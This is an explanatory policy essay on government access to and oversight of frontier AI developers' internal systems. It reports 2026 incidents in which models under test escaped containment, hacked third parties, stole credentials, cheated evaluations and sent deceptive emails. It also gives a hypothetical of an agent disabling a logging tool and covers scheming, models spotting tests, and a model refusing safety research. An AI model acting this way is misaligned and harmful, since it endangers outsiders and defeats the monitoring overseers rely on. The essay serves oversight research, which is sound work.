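# Government Access to and On-Site Oversight of Frontier AI Developers' Internal Systems

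## Internal AI systems and the case for government access

Government access to frontier AI means that public officials can examine the most advanced AI systems inside the companies that build them, including systems the public cannot use. In the lightest form, a government laboratory tests a model shortly before release. The most demanding proposals would station inspectors at a company for months or years. The subject moved from specialist papers into national politics in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under internal testing had broken into other organizations' computers.

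A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behavior depends on a huge set of numbers called model weights, which training adjusts step by step to improve the outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so developers guard them closely. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task over many steps with little human direction.

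Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, for research, coding or operations, whether or not the model is ever released. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, examined the practice in April 2025 in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that make them, sometimes for a long time. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues expected such delays to grow, because a system that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its owner as labor than as a product, and because rivals cannot learn from a model they have no access to. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI already wrote about 90%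 of the company's internal code.

Internal versions also tend to run with fewer restraints. Researchers use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, including harmful ones, and an internal agent may have permission to change the company's code or launch training runs. Stix and colleagues saw two dangers in this. A model that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, known as scheming, could use a role in AI research to gain access and resources unnoticed. Or a company could speed up its own progress so much, and so quietly, that it accumulates power no democratic institution can check. Both were forecasts, and the team conceded that outsiders knew very little about how internal systems ran. Their advice to companies included testing models for scheming before internal use, setting up a dedicated oversight board, and giving government agencies documents on a model's capabilities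 and safeguards before deploying it internally.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internal AI systems more broadly, including any model that performs privileged tasks inside a laboratory, even if customers can use it too.

On the government side, the bodies with the most direct contact are safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States has CAISSI, a center in the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. ("Super intelligence"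 is the federal government's current term for AI in general.)

The argument for letting governments see more than this rests on four premises: serious harm can arise before release; rules and tests built around release miss it; developers' own reports do not make up for that; and government can do something that private evaluators cannot. Without the last premise, the argument would support only private auditing.

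### Serious harm can arise before release

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software, and they went looking for the test's answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator control over part of the company's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

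Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on July 16, before the company knew whose model had attacked it. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on July 20 and announced this the next day. OpenAI (2026) later added that the more capable of the two models involved was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies that prototype as the main driver and the released model GPT-5.6 Sol as a lesser contributor. The break-in did not raise the agents' test scores. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research carried out a separate outside investigation.

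OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases found in a review of 141,006 test runs, and the company found a fourth in August. All four occurred in hacking exercises whose instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets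 and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

Skeptics read these events as ordinary security failures. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called the OpenAI breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and saw the same lessons in Anthropic's cases. Common Dreams quoted a critic who objected to the word "rogue" because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them. Anthropic at first similarly described its cases as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the model's own dispositions.

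Anthropic withdrew that reading in September after closer study, concluding that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When its researchers rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Even if the skeptics are right about the cause, a laboratory that cannot contain what it is testing endangers outsiders before it has sold anything, as a leaking chemical plant does.

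The incidents support narrower conclusions than advocates sometimes draw from them. Both companies had switched off safeguards to measure hacking ability, and the break-ins happened during tests, not during the everyday internal use that worried Stix and colleagues. The reported damage included stolen credentials, copied code, exposed data and, at the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, deleted records. Models under internal testing did serious harm to third parties, but a catastrophe from internal deployment remains an extrapolation.

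### Rules and tests built around release miss it

Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. All four are modeled on product safety law, in which duties begin when a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper found the same three gaps in each.

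It is unclear how far current and proposed laws cover AI systems used only inside a company. The Senate bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying non-compliant models does not cover models that stay in the developer's custody. California and New York require developers to review risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither statute defines "extensively". The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use" but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using a model to speed up commercial AI development should not qualify for the exemption, though no one has tested its limits.

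Compliance duties also tend to apply at a single point in time. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January. In February it trains the model further on its own code, connects it to new tools and runs it alongside other agents. By March the model may be a very different system, but the company has no duty to report this if it classes each change as minor under its own criteria. California and New York require quarterly summaries, which eventually cover such changes. The EU's code requires reassessment after material changes, but the developer decides which changes are material.

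Regulators also know less than companies do about internal systems. They can learn about a released product without the company's help, through user complaints, press coverage and researchers' tests, but an internal system leaves no such traces. The Senate bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular, because regulators need the information to establish their authority and need the authority to obtain the information. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but gives officials no information about their internal systems. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying data and have no independent means of checking them.

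Pre-release tests can miss misbehavior because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioral suite. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior as severe as the four incidents. Those incidents happened during testing, so a check at the end of testing could not have prevented them.

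A simpler alternative to government access is to interpret or amend the laws so that they cover internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually be read to mean more than public release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, gives arguments that the EU's Act already covers internal use but considers the question open. Kwon and Casper list several fixes that do not require placing officials inside companies, including duties that begin when a model does consequential work and a requirement to keep auditable logs. They also warn that rules covering ordinary research could discourage useful experiments. Better drafting could close much of the gap in scope and some of the gap in timing. The case for access is strongest on unequal information, which better drafting does less to fix because an official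 who receives a summary still cannot tell whether it is accurate.

### Developers' own reports do not fill the gap

Developers sometimes fail to report a problem because they have not understood it themselves. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious agent activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. When OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, the leaders responsible did not understand the earlier signs. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, which was discovered only while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations in its July report, and neither had noticed anything. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further incident of similar severity.

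There is less evidence that companies withhold what they do know. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), twenty organizations wrote that developers "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models", but gave no examples. Fortune (2026) reported safety experts' view that the OpenAI models may have crossed a risk level at which the company's own policy required a pause in development. This dispute concerns how OpenAI applied its rules, and outsiders could not settle it from public documents. PBS (2026) covered the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI and who said that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. His account is relevant to the companies' motives. No standard procedure exists for reporting on internal models,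 so a company that wanted to report fully would still have to decide for itself what a full report should include.

The companies' defenders can point out that nearly everything the public knows about these incidents came from the companies. OpenAI published a timeline that embarrassed its own managers, and Anthropic publicly corrected its first explanation and released a transcript of its worst case. Harsh official scrutiny could make companies less candid. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and other states told it to preserve documents, so a cautious lawyer might advise disclosing less in the next report.

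The order of events weakens this defense. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's own agents, and Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement. A company's openness about a break-in that the victim has already made public is poor evidence of how it would treat a failure with no outside victim. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) uses verifiable evidence, rather than "institutional faith", as the standard for accepting what AI systems produce, and the same standard suits what developers report about those systems.

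### Government can do something that private evaluators cannot

A private evaluator gets access on terms that the company accepts. METR's agreement with Anthropic is generous in that it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information, but it lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. A legislature can give officials a right of entry that does not depend on the company's consent. Kwon and Casper point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work on site at nuclear facilities with real-time monitoring data, and to the Food and Drug Administration, which receives detailed trial protocols before testing begins.

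Governments also hold knowledge that they cannot share with contractors who lack a clearance. CAISSI's remit includes joint work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency plays a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, and its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. An agency that tracks foreign hackers is usually better able than an independent laboratory to judge whether a model's skills would matter to them.

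Technical skill is a weaker argument for government access. AISI's test runs have found problems, including two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. But OpenAI turned to two private organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behavior in the Hugging Face incident. Government testing can also create the hazard it is meant to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during an AISI exercise in which it had deliberately been given internet access.

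Government involvement also doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and then kept it private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISSI's official tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is in some tension with testing the same companies' products. Governments are still distinctive in their power to compel access and their use of classified knowledge. CAISSI works with developers by voluntary agreement and runs unclassified evaluations, so on its own it offers little of either.

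## What counts as access: who sees what, where and for how long

Officials can have different kinds of "access" to the same model. One might have a week to type questions into it, while another has a desk at the developer's office and a login to its monitoring systems. Such arrangements differ in who looks, at what, how deeply, where, for how long, and with what effect. To count as access, an arrangement must at least let the official, or someone who answers to the official, ask questions whose answers the company does not write. A tester's queries to a model meet this condition, but reading the company's report about the model does not.

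The person given access may be a government employee, a contractor working for an agency, or a private evaluator. The important questions are whom that person answers to and who pays them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists terms for private evaluators who work inside developers. Under these terms, no developer should own or govern the evaluators, they should have no other significant business with developers, and their payment should not depend on what they find.

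Reviewers may examine a model, the system around it (its instructions, filters, tools and permissions), or the whole organization. A conclusion that is sound for one of these can be badly wrong for another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this an abstraction error and gives several examples. A company's public chatbot may pass an audit while a riskier research model runs internally. A model may behave well until the company connects it to a new tool. A developer may protect its public interface carefully but leave the servers that store its weights exposed.

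### How deeply: queries, internals and paperwork

The usual terms for depth of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), which borrowed "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from security and software testing and coined "outside-the-box".

With black-box access, a tester chooses inputs, sends them to the system and studies the outputs. With white-box access, the tester can read the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result), and can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further. Grey-box access lies in between. A tester might see, for example, the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and runs the system, including source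 code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

Outside-the-box access is a separate kind of access from white-box access, not a deeper level of it. Someone with only the weights cannot judge how the company collected its data or ran its tests, and someone with only the documents cannot query the model.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough. Testers can try only a small fraction of possible inputs, so they can easily miss one that triggers a failure. They also cannot tell from queries whether a model is safe or a filter is catching its bad answers. A developer that knows the test questions can correct its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can bring out dormant harmful abilities, and gradients let testers search for weaknesses systematically. To limit the risk of theft, the team proposed "de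 facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its weights.

Some auditors disagreed. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional algorithm auditor, dismisses the paper as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside universities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more moderately that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, and that it has advantages: it works whatever is inside the model, an auditor can repeat queries cheaply, and the results show how the system would behave in practice.

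The claim about behavior in practice has weakened the most, because models that suspect a test may behave better during it. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that outside evaluators now need white-box access. Apollo conducts such evaluations and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning holds even if one doesn't trust Apollo. Queries still show what a model can do when it cooperates, but they are weaker evidence that it will not do something.

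### Where, for how long, and with what effect

Evaluators who work on site can still have limited access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but could not query the model involved. In November, OpenAI agreed to host six people from Apollo Research for four months under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

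Time limits what even a well-equipped tester can find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that testing periods ran from less than a week before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo and Britain's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it, so the paper proposes three levels:

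- black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates
- grey-box access with substantial information, for significant jumps in ability
- white-box access with comprehensive information, for step changes

Access can let an official know about something, advise on it, or block it. California's law mostly provides knowledge. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break the rules. An Illinois law, SB 315, adds advice by requiring an auditor to recommend improvements wherever a company has fallen short. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. An official who learns of a danger needs separate legal power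 to block it.

### What an audit can conclude

Brundage and colleagues combine depth, breadth and time into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high AAL could show with little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it can support | What it cannot rule out |
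|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
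| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks never imagined |

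The largest practical difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness but assume the company is not lying. Auditors at AAL-3 look for lies, and AAL-4 borrows its standard from arms control, where inspectors expect the other side to cheat.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, so both levels were still research goals. They also expect AAL-4 to need government involvement, partly because auditors would need national security information.

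### An agent disables a logging tool on a Tuesday night

A hypothetical case illustrates how much the form of access matters. At 11 p.m. on a Tuesday, an AI agent inside a frontier developer is preparing a training run. A tool that logs every command the agents issue keeps slowing the job down, so the agent turns it off. The job finishes at 5 a.m. On Wednesday an engineer notices a six-hour gap in the log, restarts the tool and files a two-line ticket. Nobody can tell from the log what else the agent did in those hours. The company plans to release a successor model in four months.

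Four months later, a pre-release tester queries the successor model remotely, perhaps for a week, but never sees the ticket. With luck, the tester builds a scenario with a logging tool that gets in the model's way, and watches the model disable it in some share of attempts. This would be useful evidence of the model's tendencies, but it would not reveal that an earlier model had already done this on live systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same objection about the Hugging Face break-in.

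A quarterly auditor working at AAL-2 could learn of the incident between a few days and three months later, depending on when the next audit falls. The auditor reads a sample of logs and incident reports. If the sample includes Tuesday night, the auditor can ask why no alarm went off and who reviewed the ticket. If it does not, the auditor may report that logging works. An auditor who compared the command log with records of computing use might spot six hours of heavy computation with no commands attached. By then, the engineer's memory will have faded and the agent's working files may be gone.

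A resident inspector could learn of the gap by Wednesday lunchtime. This depends more on the inspector's access rights than on where they work, since someone with a building pass but no access to incident tickets would learn nothing. An inspector who can read the tickets can interview the engineer the same day and ask the company to preserve the agent's transcript. The inspector still relies on the engineer having noticed the gap, unless a separate tamper-evident record shows the tool switching off. The inspector must also recognize that this ticket, among hundreds, matters. OpenAI's own staff saw a warning in June and let the evaluation continue.

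An official who receives briefings learns what the company chooses to say, when it chooses, unless a law sets a deadline. Under California's law, a model's subversion of its developer's monitoring is a reportable incident only if the model uses deceptive techniques against the developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that openly switches off a slow monitoring tool probably hasn't deceived the developer. If it also forged log entries to hide the gap, and the increase in risk were serious enough, the company would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. Illinois allows 72 hours from when a company has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Below those thresholds, the official's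 next chance to learn of an incident is the quarterly summary of risks from internal use that both states require, which could easily omit something recorded only in a two-line ticket.

### Summaries, hired auditors and government customers

A company's summary fails the minimum condition because the company writes every answer. California's law leaves the developer much of the control. The summary covers whatever assessments of catastrophic risk the developer has made, and the developer can propose a reasonable schedule other than every three months. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, so officials have some reason to believe the summary. Such a summary is disclosure, and it becomes access only if officials can also demand the records behind it.

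When a private auditor reports to an agency, the auditor has access, but whether the government does depends on what reaches it and whether officials can question the auditor or direct the work. In Illinois, from 2028 at the earliest, the developer hires the auditor and must send the report to the state within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reads the statute as letting the developer make its permitted redactions first, so state officials would see the redacted version. At AAL-3, by contrast, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself, which is much closer to government access through an agent.

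*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have promised to hire auditors by December 31, and gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. Hiring auditors gives officials no access unless the terms let officials see the findings and follow up on them.

A government that buys a developer's models meets the minimum condition for access, because its staff can ask the model anything, but its view is narrow. Developers make versions for particular customers, including government agencies, and these may have different safeguards from other versions. Developers sometimes install a custom model's weights in a data center that the customer controls. An agency with such a copy might know it in great depth and still know nothing about the AI agent that switched off a logging tool at the developer's headquarters.

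Under California's law, giving a model to a third party for use counts as deployment, which requires the developer to publish a transparency report, but giving it to a third party primarily for evaluation does not. The same agency could therefore receive the same model for either purpose, and the statute does not explain how to classify an agency that tests a model while deciding whether to buy it.

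## Government testing of models before release

CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain test frontier models before release, but both depend on the developers' consent. Bills before Congress would make some testing mandatory. For now, a company largely decides whether to submit a model, which version to send and when.

### CAISSI's agreements with five developers

CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute, dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026. In August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST disclosed in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the center had renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements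 to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

The agreements let CAISSI evaluate models before and after release and carry out other research. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, because testers learn little about whether a model can write a working exploit if it refuses to try. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. TRAINS, a task force of national security specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations.

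NIST described access to models but not to companies, and it listed no right to read weights, incident tickets or the developer's own test results. It gave no minimum testing period or confidentiality terms, so outsiders cannot tell how long testers get or what they may disclose afterwards. The findings inform what NIST called "voluntary product improvements", so a developer may ignore them.

It is unclear whether the agreements cover models that a company uses only internally. NIST said its 40 evaluations included some of "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased", but did not explain why the models were unreleased. The companies may have been about to launch them, shelved them, or kept them for their own staff, so CAISI may already have tested internal-only models. But NIST framed the agreements around models "before they are publicly available", and it announced no requirement that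 companies submit models they do not plan to sell.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objects that the agreements are voluntary, that they concentrate on national security, and that a center calling itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government is not an independent evaluator. The narrow focus matters most for internal deployment, because testing whether a model could help a malicious user with bioweapons or cyberattacks does not show whether it would act against the company running it.

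### AISI's tests, including a simulated AI laboratory

UK AISI also relies on good relations with developers and tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological threats. It also studies how models behave toward the people they work for. Some of these studies simulate internal deployment by having the model act as a research assistant inside a frontier laboratory. AISI explained in November 2025 that a model in this role would have chances to weaken safety guardrails or put subtle bugs into the tools that oversee AI systems.

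Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four frontier models this way, including a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 that AISI received before release. The models worked as coding assistants in the simulated laboratory while the team looked for sabotage of safety research. The team confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models, but the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to help with the research. Refusals also delay safety work, but they are visible to supervisors, unlike sabotage, which depends on going unnoticed.

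AISI has since added a second kind of test. Kirk, Souly and colleagues studied four Claude models in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, including pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. As before, they gave each model opportunities for sabotage without suggesting it. They also placed the model partway through work in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether it would continue. A model that would never start sabotage, and so would pass the first test, might still continue it when taking over a task from another agent.

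The reviewer who covered the study as paper of the month in *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of safety research, cautioned that such a test works only if the model cannot tell it is being tested. The reviewer cited earlier work in which one change to the scaffolding, the software and instructions around a model, raised the rate of scheming from 0% to 59%. AISI's simulated laboratory would therefore have to closely resemble a company's real scaffolding before its results could predict behavior inside that company. Testing a model before release does not give AISI a right to inspect that scaffolding.

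AISI's hacking tests have problems too. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a high score may partly reflect cheating. In the same month, models took unauthorized actions on the live internet during tests for which AISI had switched off key safety filters. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that AISI counted 19 actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake GitHub identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the maintainers of real software. AISI traced the actions to a few connected behaviors and began building stricter network controls and real-time monitoring.

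### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had exceptional hacking ability, and the White House began work on its own testing program. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above the threshold and therefore a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still under development. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer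 and the government choose together. This access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

The 30 days were a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

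In October the Federation of American Scientists criticized letting the NSA director both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the models first, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. It conceded that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considered this manageable because the centers already have the staff and secure facilities.

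### From voluntary testing to unofficial approval

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. On June 26, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked it to limit the launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and concludes that the program is voluntary in name only.

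The center is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The White House disputes that conclusion. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter said officials were deciding which organizations could use the newest models, while a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

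OpenAI's statement is the strongest evidence for an unofficial approval process, because the company publicly described the request while complying with it. Any claim about what would have happened if OpenAI had refused is an inference from Anthropic's treatment two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

On August 4 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others to review the finished framework. According to Nolan, the companies present agreed to it. The administration did not publish it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still listing its unknown terms in mid-October. What the public knows comes mainly from people who attended or were briefed. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms:

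- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- During the 30-day review, developers or officials must keep the model in a high-security environment and log in detail who uses it.
- Officials from several offices conduct the review.
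- The administration encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, not early versions.

Under another reported term, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan took the phrase to mean the developer's own staff, which would make this the only known part of the framework that restricts internal deployment. If the phrase refers to government employees, the term is an ordinary security precaution and does not restrict internal deployment.

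The administration's defenders cited national security and the fact that the framework is still changing as reasons for secrecy, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." The order supports that distinction because it classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out.

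A Semafor columnist suggested a less sinister explanation, that the government's testing methods are so immature that there is little to hide yet. If so, publishing them would be more useful, because outside researchers could help improve them. Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the AI Now Institute, noted in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public can't judge the benchmarks or the evaluations based on them.

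### The request that Washington test first

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their newest models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. Koopman (2026), in the City AM article *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official justified the request to reporters by saying "they're American companies", and said it was already policy for the US government to test every new frontier model first.

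Such a policy could have come from the executive order, which gives the government its 30 days before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners". In August, nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could be such a partner. If AISI is one, the American review comes first under the order.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that access was initially limited to American organizations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this gap but said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had "strong relationships" with all frontier developers.

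On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times carried the news in a Reuters story, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), to which neither the companies nor the president's representatives had responded.

The episode lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that AISI's access is fragile. A request from another government, with no published legal order behind it, was apparently enough to cut the institute off from one of the most capable models in the world. The loss matters for testing because AISI has published work on sabotage by internal research assistants, while the new American process was built to measure hacking. Testing in sequence would also tighten schedules that sometimes give AISI less than a week with a model.

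### Budget, staff and published results

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. In April the Commerce Department hired a director for CAISSI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The center has also lost staff, and former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center to report informally to a White House office.

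At Brundage and colleagues' estimated prices, CAISI's entire budget would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits a year, or two for each of the five companies with agreements. Auditing all five at AAL-3 would exceed the budget. Government staff may cost less than private auditors, and other agencies lend evaluators, but CAISI also has to pay for writing guidance and standards from the same budget.

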